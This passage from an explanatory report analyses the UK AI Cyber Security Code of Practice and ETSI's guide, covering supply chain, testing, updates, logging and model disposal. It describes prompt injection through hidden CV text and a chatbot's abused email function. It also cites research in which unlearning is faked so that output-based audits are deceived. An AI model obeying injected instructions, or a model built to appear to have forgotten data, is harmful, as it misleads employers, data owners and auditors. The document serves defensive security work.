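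| 6. Infrastructure | 5 of 6 | Developers, System Operators | No difference |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 of 6 | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Data Custodians have no duty |
| 8. Documentation | 3 of 6 | Developers | No difference |
| 9. Testing | 2 of 6 | Developers, System Operators | No difference |

John Sotiropoulos of Kainos wrote the Code's implementation guide, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that introduces both documents. He also co-leads the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common weaknesses in software built on large language models (LLMs). DSIT planned to submit the guide to ETSI along with the Code, and ETSI then published its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in May 2025.

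The guide applies the provisions to four scenarios:

- **Chatbot app:** an organisation, such as a shop, hospital or council, builds a chatbot on another company's language model, which it reaches through an API.
- **Fraud detection:** a mid-size software company further trains an openly available model on financial transactions and hosts the result.
- **LLM provider:** a technology company builds a large model for text, audio and images and sells access through an API.
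- **Open-access LLM:** a small organisation builds a language model for a specialist use, such as contract negotiation, and publishes it for others to download.

### Staff training and secure design (principles 1 and 2)

Under principle 1, organisations shall include AI security in their cyber security training, adapt it to each person's job and require all staff to keep up with new threats. They shall also train their programmers to write secure code for AI. In the chatbot scenario, engineers learn to check inputs for injected instructions, risk officers learn threat modelling and IT staff learn to maintain security controls. The small team behind the open-access model can teach itself from published material. Organisations shall review the training regularly, and the UK government interprets "regularly" as anything from continuously to annually, depending on the risk.

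Training may help someone notice an attack, though it cannot block one. For example, a recruiter who knows that a CV can contain hidden instructions is more likely to question a strange shortlist. Principle 2 adds that organisations should encourage employees to report security risks.

Most of principle 2 concerns decisions made before coding begins. A Developer or System Operator shall document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks of using AI and how it will reduce them. This may lead it to choose a simpler system. For example, the UK government suggests that a company that only needs summaries or sentiment analysis should consider a specialised algorithm, because a language model adds complexity and risk. Developers and System Operators shall also make sure that the system can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The Code does not specify how resistant the system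 must be, so two companies could both claim to comply even if one's product is much more resistant than the other's.

The main protection against indirect prompt injection is least privilege. The Code requires Developers and System Operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs when it connects to other systems or data, which limits the damage a model can do if it obeys a hidden instruction. They must also assess the risks of those permissions. The UK government recommends listing every proposed connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could cause. The assessment should cover everything the model might do, including using its connections in the wrong order.

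Two other requirements address supply-chain tampering. A Developer or System Operator shall assess the security risks of any external component it uses and investigate any external provider it works with. It also "should" ensure that the provider follows the Code. A small company may struggle to get this assurance from a large cloud or model provider, so in the open-access scenario the guide allows the team to read the provider's published documentation instead and record its findings.

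Principle 2 also gives Data Custodians a duty, although its label does not mention them. They shall ensure that the system's intended use and security controls suit the sensitivity of its training data. This could reduce the risk of model inversion. For instance, if the old CVs mention illnesses, the data supplier could object to a tool that lets outsiders submit unlimited test applications.

But an outside supplier may not know enough to object, because it must judge the system even though nobody has to discuss it with them. Developers have to include a Data Custodian in discussions about a system's data only if the custodian belongs to their own organisation. DSIT narrowed this provision because the draft seemed to require developers to involve outside organisations.

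### Threat modelling and unresolved threats (principle 3)

The Code requires Developers and System Operators to analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks. Their threat models should cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. They must repeat the process whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Before changing the detection threshold in the fraud scenario, the company would need to consider whether the new threshold could help criminals with evasion, which means shaping an input so that the model misclassifies it.

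The Code also requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system does not need. If a chatbot handles only text but its model also accepts images, an attacker may have an extra way in. The chatbot's builder can block images in its own software. The LLM provider can also sell a separate text-only API, which gives every customer a safer starting point.

System Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they find, but they have considerable freedom because they take into account the cost and how much risk they are willing to accept. The UK government gives an example in which an organisation rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. This is reasonable if only trusted staff write the documents, but less so if the documents include emails or reports from outside.

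Provision 3.4 of the published Code recommends continuous monitoring of infrastructure, using the word "should", although DSIT reported that it had changed 3.4 from "should" to "shall". In the draft, provision 3.5 recommended applying controls to known risks, and 3.6 recommended continuous monitoring. According to DSIT, 3.5 became 3.4 and 3.6 became 3.1.3. In the published Code, however, the provision on controls is 3.1.3 and uses "shall", while the one on monitoring is 3.4 and uses "should". DSIT probably swapped the two numbers in its response, so monitoring is only a recommendation.

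When a Developer finds a threat that it cannot resolve, it shall tell System Operators, who shall tell End-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. An LLM provider might list known weaknesses in its API documentation. The Developer of a document-summarising chatbot would warn the System Operator about indirect prompt injection, so that the operator could check incoming PDFs.

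This chain works less well when one Developer supplies another. Suppose the employer runs the recruitment tool on its own servers, so the software firm is only a Developer. The model maker's duty is then to warn the employer, which it may never have heard of. The Code does not explicitly require the model maker to warn the software firm, which is its customer and the company best placed to redesign the tool. In practice the model maker would probably publish the warning, but a firm that wanted to be sure of receiving it would need a contract requiring the model maker to send it.

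### Human oversight (principle 4)

Developers and System Operators should design AI systems so that people can oversee them, and Developers should make outputs easy to assess, for example by explaining them. Oversight gives an organisation a chance to catch the results of poisoning or prompt injection before they do harm. The principle's only requirement, marked by "shall" instead of "should", applies when an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk. In that case, Developers or System Operators shall build, verify and maintain technical measures that support that oversight.

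The UK government suggests matching the kind of oversight to the possible harm. If a chatbot books appointments, it may be enough that staff can cancel them. If it offers customers personalised packages, which carries greater legal and reputational risk, a person should approve each offer before it goes out. The government also warns against designs that condition reviewers to click an approve button without thinking.

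For a hiring chatbot, the guide recommends regularly checking a sample of candidates the AI flagged as unsuitable, to see whether human reviewers were right to confirm or overrule it. This could reveal bias or careless reviewing, but it would miss the attack David C described, in which an unsuitable candidate hides text in a CV to get accepted. To catch that, the employer would also need to check a sample of candidates the AI recommended.

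Developers should also verify that the system contains the security controls the Data Custodian specified. The UK government's draft made this a requirement, using "shall" instead of "should". DSIT described the change as adding a need to verify the controls and did not mention that the requirement had become a recommendation. In the recruitment example, the data supplier therefore "shall" ensure that the controls suit the data, but the software firm only "should" check that it has built them.

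The remaining provision recommends that Developers and System Operators tell End-users about prohibited uses. For example, a chatbot that summarises documents could warn people at the start of each conversation not to upload classified files.

### Inventories, recovery and sensitive data (principle 5)

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians shall keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They shall have ways to track, authenticate and secure those assets and manage their versions. AI assets include models, datasets and prompts as well as ordinary software. The UK government also suggests keeping an internal copy of the packages a system uses. In the LiteLLM attack, this would have helped a firm that checked new versions before adding them, but not one whose copy updated automatically from the public repository.

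System Operators "shall" adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and "should" be able to restore a known good state, meaning a version of the model, data and settings saved before the attack. Poisoning makes this difficult because even the oldest saved model may contain the fault. The UK government accepts that restoration may be impossible and the organisation may have to train a new model. It therefore advises the fraud detection company to keep its latest clean dataset as well as earlier models. Staff could use a manual process while the company recovers.

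The provision on restoring a good state applies only to System Operators, although a Developer may have the only copy of the weights. Principle 6 partly makes up for this by requiring both Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, which would be hard to test without a good version to restore.

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians shall also check and clean data and inputs, as far as their access allows. In the recruitment example, the model maker would check text from the web, the data supplier would check the old CVs, and whoever runs the tool would check new applications. These checks are an important protection against data poisoning but a weaker one against prompt injection, because software cannot reliably recognise every hidden instruction.

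The duty to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access extends to End-users, although none of the Code's labels list them. The UK government originally addressed it to "all responsible stakeholders". DSIT said it kept the provision because the requirement was important, but did not explain why the new wording named End-users. The guide suggests measures such as encryption, restricted access and alerts for unusual downloads, which are tasks for an organisation rather than an individual user. Developers have an additional duty to put proportionate protections in place for confidential training data and weights.

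### API limits and separate environments (principle 6)

The Code requires a Developer that offers an API to outsiders to protect the system against attacks through it. Limiting the query rate hinders model extraction and slows attempts to poison a model that learns from its users. The UK government does not recommend a number, and its example for an LLM provider uses a placeholder, "X requests per minute". The right limit depends on how heavily honest customers use the service.

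A per-user limit does little against an attacker with thousands of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported. The guide therefore also suggests looking for abnormal behaviour, such as a sudden rise in repetitive queries. Chatbot builders should limit access to their own products too, because an attacker could use the chatbot to query the model behind it. The LLM provider might see only the chatbot builder's account, so the builder would be more likely to identify the attacker.

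Developers shall also create separate environments for development and for tuning models, with technical barriers around them and as few permissions as possible. Non-public training data shall stay in the training and development environments. The software firm would fine-tune its model on the old CVs in one environment and move only the finished model to the live service, so an intruder who broke into the live service would not find the CVs there. The separation would not prevent model inversion, because the finished model may still reveal information it learned from the CVs.

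The other requirements apply to both Developers and System Operators. They shall review who has access to their APIs, models, data and training pipelines. They shall publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which for a small organisation could be a contact address and a promise to reply within 48 hours. They also need a tested plan for managing incidents. A chatbot company, for example, might plan to switch to another model provider or use pre-written answers if its usual provider fails.

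Developers and System Operators should ensure that their contracts with cloud companies support these measures. In the guide's example, a chatbot company switches providers after its current one refuses to include commitments on encryption, data retention and retraining in the contract. That option depends on another provider accepting the terms.

### Poorly documented components (principle 7)

Under the Code, Developers and System Operators shall follow secure supply-chain processes. One common tool is a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. The UK government notes that these lists cover software libraries but not models or datasets, and that the equivalent for machine learning is still developing. In the meantime, it suggests tracking models and datasets separately and using hashes to check the files.

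A System Operator may still use or adapt a model or component with poor documentation or security, but it shall be able to justify the decision in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier exists. The guide is more permissive. In its example, a fraud detection company finds a model on a public site that has no documentation, and the developer cannot provide any. The company adopts it anyway because it produces fewer false alarms than any other model, and records the comparison.

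In such cases, Developers and System Operators shall assess the risks and add protections. The fraud detection company scans the file for hidden code, tests the model against attacks and tries it first on low-risk cases. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing. These precautions are sensible, but they might miss a fault that appears only in response to a trigger the testers do not know. The company records in its justification why it accepted that risk, but doing so does not reduce the risk.

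It is less clear why the justification is the System Operator's job. The UK government's draft had assigned it to Developers, who often choose the component. If the software firm built the recruitment tool on an undocumented model and the employer ran the tool on its own servers, the employer, as System Operator, would have to justify a choice it had not made. The software firm would only have to assess the risk and add protections. The employer would also have to share the justification with End-users, so it would first need to get the facts from the firm.

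The mention of Data Custodians in principle 7's label is probably left over from an earlier version. DSIT's account of principle 7 describes provisions on documenting training data, which the published Code places under principle 8. These provisions now apply only to Developers, so moving them left Data Custodians with no duties under principle 7.

The Code also requires Developers and System Operators to repeat evaluations of released models that they intend to use, which helps them find faults the model maker missed or did not report. System Operators must tell End-users before they update a model. The UK government suggests giving a month's notice and a chance to test the new version, but it also gives an example in which a company fixes critical vulnerabilities in outside components within 48 hours. An operator that had to replace a poisoned model could not follow both. The Code sets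 no notice period, so a short warning before an urgent update would comply.

### Tracing poisoned data and checking model files (principle 8)

Under Principle 8, Developers shall document the system's design and their plans for maintaining it, and should share this documentation with System Operators and Data Custodians further down the supply chain. It should cover the sources of training data, the system's limits and how it might fail.

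Developers that train on public data shall also record how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose an attacker adds poisoned text to a web page on 3 March and the site's owner removes it on 10 March. The record would help in the following way:

1. When the Developer collects the page, it records the address and the time. It also records which dataset the page went into and which models it trained on that dataset.
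2. Months later, someone reports that the page contained poisoned text between 3 and 10 March.
3. The Developer searches its records for the address. If the address is missing, the Developer did not collect the page from there.
4. If the address is present, the Developer compares the dates. A copy from 1 March predates the attack and one from 12 March follows the clean-up, so both should be free of that text. A copy from 6 March probably contains it.
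5. The Developer identifies the models trained on the affected copy. It can then test them, return to an earlier version or retrain without the page.

Without the date, the Developer would know only that it had used the page at some point. Even with the date, the method depends on somebody discovering the attack and working out when it happened. It can also miss copies of the same text at other addresses. If the Developer downloaded a ready-made dataset, it needs to know when the curator copied each page, and the curator may not have recorded this.

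The difference between "shall" and "should" matters here too. A Developer that recorded only the names of its sources and a general description of how it collected and used them could argue that it had met the requirement, but it would be unable to carry out the comparison in step 4. The requirement covers only public data, so it would not apply to the CVs the software firm bought. For commercial datasets, the UK government suggests recording the supplier's contact details and a link to its documentation.

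The Code requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can detect whether an attacker has replaced a genuine model file with an altered one. The Developer runs the finished file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character value, and publishes that value with the model. The recipient runs the downloaded file through the same formula and compares the results. If an attacker has changed even one weight, the two values will almost certainly differ, and the recipient should discard the file. With current methods, nobody can feasibly design a different file that produces the same SHA-256 value.

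An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and its hash. The UK government therefore suggests that the open-access developer publish the hash on sites that host models, on its own website and in its code repository. A recipient that checks a second source would then notice the substitution, unless the attacker had altered that one too.

The Code contains no explicit instruction for recipients to check a hash. The closest provision is the requirement under principle 5 to have ways of authenticating assets. A customer that uses a model through an API has no file to check, so it has to trust that the provider is running the advertised model.

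The Code is inconsistent about prompt records. Principle 8 says Developers "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings, but principle 2 says they "shall" keep an audit trail that covers how they manage prompts throughout the lifecycle. A Developer that read only principle 8, on documentation, could mistake a requirement for a recommendation. After an attack on the recruitment tool, the log could show whether someone had secretly changed the scoring instructions.

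### Testing before release and before deployment (principle 9)

The Code requires Developers to assess the security of every model, application and system before releasing it. System Operators must then test the system before deploying it, with support from Developers. Both rounds are necessary because some faults depend on how the customer sets up the system. The software firm could test whether hidden text changes a candidate's score, but only the employer could test what happens once the tool has access to the employer's files.

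The UK government does not define the support that Developers have to give. It only recommends that they share their test results with System Operators, although the results could save operators a lot of work. In the guide's fraud scenario, the Developer reports that its model is worse at stopping evasion when a transaction involves a shop the customer has used before. An operator that knew this could give those payments extra attention. Otherwise, it might test only transactions with unfamiliar shops and conclude that the model was reliable.

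Developers and System Operators should use independent testers with relevant AI skills. The guide suggests red teaming as one way to test. An LLM provider could hire a specialist team, while a small open-access developer could invite volunteers.

Developers should also check that a model's outputs do not let operators or users work out confidential details of the model or its training data. This check addresses model extraction and inversion. The fraud detection company might replace exact scores with broad risk levels so that an attacker would learn less from each query. The Code also recommends checking that outputs do not give operators or users unintended influence over the system.

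The recommendation on outputs can conflict with human oversight. For principle 4, the UK government suggests a dashboard that shows reviewers which factors led the model to flag a transaction, but for principle 9 it suggests hiding the model's decision logic. The company could give detailed explanations to its reviewers and only risk levels to everyone else. However, employees who use the system are also End-users, and the Code includes End-users among those who should not be able to reverse engineer the system, so the company would have to decide how far to trust its reviewers.

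### How the duties vary among the four scenarios

An organisation's duties depend largely on which parts of the system it controls. The table shows the guide's examples for four of the provisions.

| Task | Chatbot app | Fraud detection | LLM provider | Open-access LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a good state | Back up prompts, reference data and API settings | Back up clean data and model versions | Keep secure copies of weights, settings and training data | Keep copies of models and data to release a corrected version |
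| Limiting API queries | Limit its own website and API | Limit its website and API | Limit requests from each user | Not applicable |
| Publishing hashes | Not applicable | Give them to clients that receive the model | Give them to cloud companies that host the model | Publish them in several places |
| Testing before release | Focus on hidden instructions in uploaded PDFs | Focus on evasion | Include extraction, memorised data and attempts to bypass safety rules | Same as the LLM provider, with a published summary |

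The chatbot builder has no weights to protect or publish, so it deals mainly with inputs, permissions and its contract with the model provider. If it fine-tuned the model, it would also have to track and protect the training data. The LLM provider has to protect the model and the service through which customers use it.

The Code describes some provisions as "less applicable" to open-source models and refers Developers to the guide for details. In its open-access scenario, the guide marks only five suggested controls under principles 1 to 9 as not applicable. Two of these are rate limits and an API gateway (software that checks and manages incoming requests). The requirement to protect an API applies only to Developers that offer one, so a Developer that just publishes files would not have had this duty anyway.

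The other three exemptions depend on the organisation's size, not its openness. A small team does not need a formal risk management framework, a governance process for approving threat models or a formal supply-chain framework. It still has to assess risks, model threats and check its components, but it can use simpler methods such as templates and a shared wiki.

Some tasks pass to the organisation that downloads the model. The guide gives the example of a law firm that combines an open-access model with its confidential case files. The firm would have to control access to those files and protect any API through which it offered the system to others. The original developer cannot see how the firm uses the model, so the UK government suggests that the developer give customers instructions for monitoring it. The developer can forbid misuse in its licence and publish a new version if it discovers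 poisoning, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

None of the four scenarios covers a large company that publishes a model's weights. Such a company could not limit the queries made to copies running on other people's computers. It would also not qualify for the exemptions for small teams.

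## The UK Code on deployment, maintenance and disposal

The last four principles contain 15 provisions, nine of which use "shall". They apply mainly once a system is in use, when the Developer often has no direct contact with the people using it. In that case, the System Operator has to pass on information and patches.

### Guidance and warnings for End-users (principle 10)

Principle 10 has no role label, so organisations have to find their duties in the text. System Operators have duties under all five provisions, and Developers under three. The principle opens by advising organisations to consider testing systems before deployment. This could mislead readers who skipped principle 9, which makes the same testing a requirement for System Operators.

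Provision 10.1 requires System Operators to tell End-users where and how the system will use, access and store their data, including whether the data will be used to retrain a model and whether employees or partners will read it. A recruiter who knows that the software firm's staff review conversations might leave out an applicant's medical details. If the Developer is a separate organisation, it must give the System Operator this information, because an operator that only connects to an API cannot see what happens to the data afterwards.

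Provision 10.2 divides the work in the same way for guidance on using, managing, integrating and configuring the system. Provision 10.2.1 requires the operator's guidance to cover appropriate use, limitations and possible failures. In the UK government's examples, a chatbot builder warns that its product may handle ambiguous questions poorly, and an LLM provider warns that its model may write insecure code.

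System Operators shall also tell End-users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly (10.2.2). In one of the guide's examples, a hiring chatbot stops accepting Word documents and takes only PDFs to block certain attacks. In another, the operator switches off a chatbot's email function after an attacker abuses it through prompt injection. Without an explanation, recruiters might mistake either change for a fault and try to work around it.

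The only recommendation in the principle is 10.3, on supporting End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident. The UK government suggests having language-model experts available to find out whether a chatbot's bad answers came from a model update, a malicious input or a configuration error. The cause affects who has to act, since the Developer would normally have to correct a faulty update, while the operator could correct its own settings.

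### Passing on security updates (principle 11)

Developers shall provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who shall deliver the updates to End-users (11.1). The table shows what each party passes to the next under principles 10 and 11.

| What passes along | Developer's part | System Operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about data use (10.1) | Supplies them, if it is a separate organisation | Tells End-users | Recruiters may enter confidential data without knowing who can read it |
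| Guidance (10.2, 10.2.1) | Supplies the necessary information, if it is a separate organisation | Gives End-users accessible guidance, including the system's limits | Recruiters may rely on the tool for tasks it does badly |
| Security updates (11.1, 10.2.2) | Provides them where possible and notifies the operator | Delivers and explains them | The old version may stay in use without recruiters knowing that it is vulnerable |

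The Code has no fallback if an operator fails to act. It sets no deadline for installing a patch, and it does not require the Developer to check that the operator has installed it or to contact End-users directly.

How much this matters depends on where the model runs. Suppose a Developer finds that a kind of hidden text gets past its model's defences, and trains a new version that resists it. If the Developer hosts the model, it can replace the old version for every customer at once. But provision 11.3 recommends that Developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering versioned APIs, which let customers stay on an older version for a time. The Developer can eventually withdraw that version, though this might break products that depend on it.

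If the employer runs the recruitment tool on its own servers, the software firm can supply the patch but may be unable to install it. The old version would stay in use until the employer acted, and attackers might learn from the patch notice what to try. A contract could give the firm the right to install urgent patches itself or to warn recruiters directly. The problem is greater for a Developer that publishes its weights, because it may not know who its operators are. In the guide's open-access scenario, the team posts updates on community forums, where only operators who read the forums will see them.

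The UK government recommends automatic updates where possible, so that updating depends less on someone remembering to act. But automatic updates can also install a malicious release, as could have happened with the compromised version of LiteLLM. The guide therefore combines them with automated tests, a gradual release and a way to return to the previous version.

#### When no patch is possible

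Provision 11.1.1 requires Developers to have mechanisms and contingency plans to reduce security risks, particularly where they cannot provide updates. The guide's examples mostly concern old software. A chatbot connected to an outdated customer database cannot be updated, so its owner limits the rate of requests and keeps more detailed logs. The fraud detection company has an old model on a platform it cannot upgrade, so it isolates the model from critical systems and monitors it for intrusions.

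AI systems also have weaknesses that no update can fully remove, such as prompt injection. In those cases, a contingency plan could be to remove permissions or a feature, as in the example of the chatbot's email function.

The Developer must plan, but many of these measures can be carried out only on the operator's network. In the open-access scenario, the Developer can only recommend that customers run the old model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. The Code sets no minimum period for providing updates. Developers "should" share their maintenance plans with System Operators but are not required to, so a buyer may need to ask how long support will last.

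#### Why a major update needs new tests

Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing (11.2). With an ordinary software patch, testers can concentrate on the changed lines of code and whatever depends on them. But retraining can change a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will be different. After an update meant only to improve its knowledge of accounting jobs, a model that used to ignore hidden instructions may start following them.

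The guide's examples of major updates include retraining the fraud model on new datasets and moving a chatbot to a new major version of its underlying LLM. The chatbot's builder has to check that its guardrails (rules that restrict what the system does) work with the new model, even though the builder's own code hasn't changed.

The Code does not define "major", so a Developer might call a one-line change to a system prompt minor even though it could alter every applicant's score. How a Developer labels an update can also affect whether testing is mandatory. Provision 9.1 requires Developers to test every model, application and system they release, so they "shall" test an update that counts as a new release. A Developer that describes the same change as an update to an existing product could argue that it only "should" test it.

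Operators have some protection either way, because they shall repeat evaluations of released models that they intend to use. Early access under Provision 11.3 would make these evaluations easier. In the guide's examples, an LLM provider runs a quarterly preview programme, and an open-access team gives selected customers test versions under confidentiality agreements.

### Logging and monitoring (principle 12)

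Principle 12's only requirement is that System Operators log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (12.1). The principle recommends that Operators also analyse the logs for unwanted outputs, anomalies and breaches (12.2). It also recommends that both Operators and Developers monitor a system's internal states, where this would help with security (12.3), and its performance over time (12.4).

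DSIT changed the wording of 12.1 because the draft's reference to "inputs and outputs" had confused some respondents. The final text does not specify whether "actions" include a user's prompts and the model's answers. The UK government advises chatbot builders to log details such as times and session numbers, and to avoid keeping full prompts or answers unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting.

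This protects privacy but omits the inputs and outputs that David C recommended logging, which makes attacks harder to investigate. A log of times and session numbers might show that someone uploaded a CV at 2.03 pm, but not that the CV contained hidden instructions. The employer could address this by keeping the original CVs securely for a limited period and recording which file each session used.

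The log retention period is also a compromise. In the guide's examples, the chatbot builder keeps logs for a year and the open-access team keeps them for six months. Either could delete the evidence of a poisoning attack before discovering the attack.

For 12.2, the guide suggests automatic alerts. The fraud detection company would investigate if its model suddenly flagged far more transactions than usual, which could result from a change in customers' behaviour, a fault or an attack. An LLM provider would look for sudden increases in requests on sensitive topics. These alerts would help catch an attack that changes the pattern of results, but a single applicant who tricked the recruitment tool would probably not trigger an alert.

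Internal states are the calculations inside a model, such as how much weight it gives to each piece of information. If the fraud model suddenly gives less weight to a transaction's location, criminals may have tampered with the model or changed their methods. The chatbot builder takes no action under 12.3 because another company runs the model and only that company can inspect its internals. The Code gives this recommendation to both roles, but in many products only the Developer can follow it.

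The guide's chatbot builder also does nothing under 12.4, on the grounds that nobody trains the model on its users' prompts. This reasoning is incomplete, because the LLM provider could replace the model or change its settings. Elsewhere the guide suggests tracking how often a human has to take over a conversation, and a rise in that number could be a sign of such a change.

### Transferring a model or dataset (provision 13.1)

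DSIT added principle 13 after the consultation, partly to match the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle. Respondents therefore had no chance to comment on its wording.

Both provisions require Developers and System Operators to involve Data Custodians. Under Provision 13.1, a Developer or System Operator that decides to "transfer or share ownership of" training data or a model must also "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, the provision requires a company that sells a model to destroy it.

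For a sale, the instruction makes sense if it means the seller should delete its own copies after the buyer receives the model. That reading fails when two companies share ownership, since both may need a copy. The UK government is more practical in the guide, which describes a policy for "secure transfer and disposal" and procedures for transferring or deleting data. In the chatbot and fraud detection scenarios, Data Custodians have to approve each action. On this reading, a company protects what it hands over and securely deletes what nobody should keep.

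Suppose the software firm sells its recruitment business. It would ask the data supplier whether the buyer may have the old CVs, send the model and any permitted data securely, and delete any copies it had no reason to keep. The guide does not explicitly include this deletion in a transfer, so the seller and buyer should agree on it in their contract.

The Code's stated reason for 13.1 is to deal with security problems that might pass from one AI system to another. Deleting the seller's copy would not solve them, because a poisoned model remains poisoned after the sale. The buyer would need the seller's test results and training data records, and should run its own tests. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the European standard based on the Code, tidies the wording of the reason but keeps the instruction to dispose of the assets.

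The role of Data Custodians is also unclear. The Code requires others to "involve" them but does not define the word or require the custodians to respond. If the data supplier refused permission, or had gone out of business, the software firm would have to rely on its contract and data protection law to decide what to do.

### Deleting a retired system (provision 13.2)

A Developer or System Operator that decommissions a model or system shall securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision does not mention weights, although the principle's title refers to model disposal. In the guide's example, a fraud detection company deletes its model weights as well as its transaction data and settings.

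Weights need protection even after the training data has gone. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, which the guide cites, describes a model as "a representation of the data on which it was trained". An attacker who obtained a discarded model could use model inversion or membership inference to learn about the people in that data. A complete deletion would have to cover several kinds of material:

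| Item | What it can contain | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's abilities and sometimes details of training records | Live servers, staff computers, customers' systems |
| Checkpoints, which are versions saved during training | Much of what the finished model contains | Training storage |
| Backups | Any of the data, models or settings | Offline storage and recovery sites |
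| Fine-tuned copies | What the model learned in the original training and in fine-tuning | Other products and teams |
| Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text or images | Information about the original documents | Search databases |
| Logs | Questions, answers and users' identities | Monitoring tools and suppliers' systems |
| Credentials | Access to other systems | Settings files and automated scripts |

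Credentials, unlike the rest, have to be revoked so that other systems no longer accept them, which nobody did before the LiteLLM attack. Deleting the owner's copy of an API key does not stop an attacker who has already copied the key from using it.

Finding every copy of the data is likely to be the longest part of disposal. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a European training course on AI and personal data, advises technical teams to look for personal data in the live system, backups and test environments. It also advises them to identify the programs that send data to the system or use its outputs. If one connection to a retired fraud detector stayed active, customers could keep receiving false alarms.

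Ordinary deletion may leave data in backups or on a disk, where someone could recover it. The course describes two stronger methods: overwriting the storage, and cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its keys. Cryptographic erasure works only if the data was already encrypted and no copy of the keys survives. The team should then record what it deleted, when, and who authorised it.

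The right method also depends on the likely attacker. NCSC's *Secure sanitisation and disposal of storage media* aims to defeat people with commercial recovery tools or forensic services, but warns that its advice will not stop "a skilled, well-funded laboratory". That level of protection may be enough for a shop's chatbot, but the maker of a valuable model might decide to physically destroy the disks.

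#### Reasons to keep some material

Deleting everything at once can leave an organisation without material it later needs. The NCSC tells organisations to consider how long they may need to explain or defend decisions based on a model's output, and whether they would need logs, weights or training data to do so. If a rejected applicant challenged the recruitment tool's score after the employer had deleted everything, the employer might be unable to explain it. Deletion can also create security problems. The NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* lists the loss of a known safe state to return to among the risks of decommissioning. Records of training sources can also remain useful, because newer models may have been trained on the same pages.

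The word "applicable" in 13.2 gives organisations room to archive such material. But the chatbot builder in the guide deletes all its conversation logs, with no exception for disputes. ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025), its version of the guide, adds that nobody should be able to reinstate a retired system, which is hard to reconcile with archiving a complete copy of it. Organisations could address this by keeping only what a specific purpose requires, encrypting it, restricting access and setting a date for deletion. The Code does not specify when a Developer may stop protecting archived weights, although the EU's code for the most capable models specifies when protection ends.

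### Why deleting data does not change a trained model

Each training example slightly changes a model's weights, and later examples change many of the same weights again, so the finished model has no separate part that belongs to one record. If the software firm deletes the old CVs from its disks, that doesn't change the weights or remove anything the model learned from the CVs.

The most reliable way to remove the influence of particular data is to retrain the model without it. This is expensive for a large model, and the developer must still have the rest of the data. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted records.

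The Code does not mention unlearning, and 13.2 applies only when an organisation retires a model or system. But an organisation may need to remove data from a system it wants to keep, for example after finding poisoned documents. ETSI notes that a system containing personal data may also need partial deletion and a model update when a user exercises the right to be forgotten.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that unlearning can do this reliably for language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between removing knowledge and suppressing it. A model with suppressed knowledge stops revealing it in response to ordinary questions, but the information may remain in its weights. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods, which are common and work by adjusting the weights, as suppression, and describes true forgetting as an open challenge.

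*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in five languages and found that it mostly affected a model's later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. A single adjustment to the model's internal activity while it was running recovered 50% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Anyone with the weights could make this adjustment, but a customer with only API access normally could not.

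A model may also infer a removed fact from related ones. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), most existing methods target individual facts and leave related knowledge intact. For example, a model that no longer recalled an applicant's illness might infer it from a long absence and a request for adjustments at work. The paper's method finds these supporting facts and removes enough of them to break the connection. Forgetting was much deeper in the paper's tests, but using the method requires deciding how much related knowledge the model should lose.

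*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that even removing every trace of information from a model's weights gives no guarantee about its outputs, because generative models generalise beyond their training data. If the software firm retrained without any CV that mentioned an illness, the tool might still mark down people with career gaps, so the firm would need to test for that separately.

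#### Checking a claim of deletion

Under the guide, Data Custodians should verify deletion when an organisation retires a system. They can inspect deletion records, but these cannot prove that no other copy exists. Checking that a model no longer retains particular data is harder still. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes three parties: a data owner who requests deletion, a model provider who carries it out and an auditor who checks the result. The first two correspond roughly to the Code's Data Custodian and Developer, but the Code has no equivalent of the auditor.

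A provider can mislead an auditor who checks only a model's outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed that a provider could make a model appear to have forgotten data while leaving its internal representations unchanged. Models altered this way passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. They also built a check that compares the internal representations of the original and altered models. It was 98.9% accurate when the provider had to remove a whole category of data and 94.9% accurate for individual records. The main experiments used image and face recognition models, so these figures may not hold for language models.

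A data supplier would rarely have the access that the comparison requires. The software firm would also have to keep the original model, which contains the unwanted data, until the auditor had finished comparing the two. The auditor must be able to trust the system that reports what is happening inside the models.

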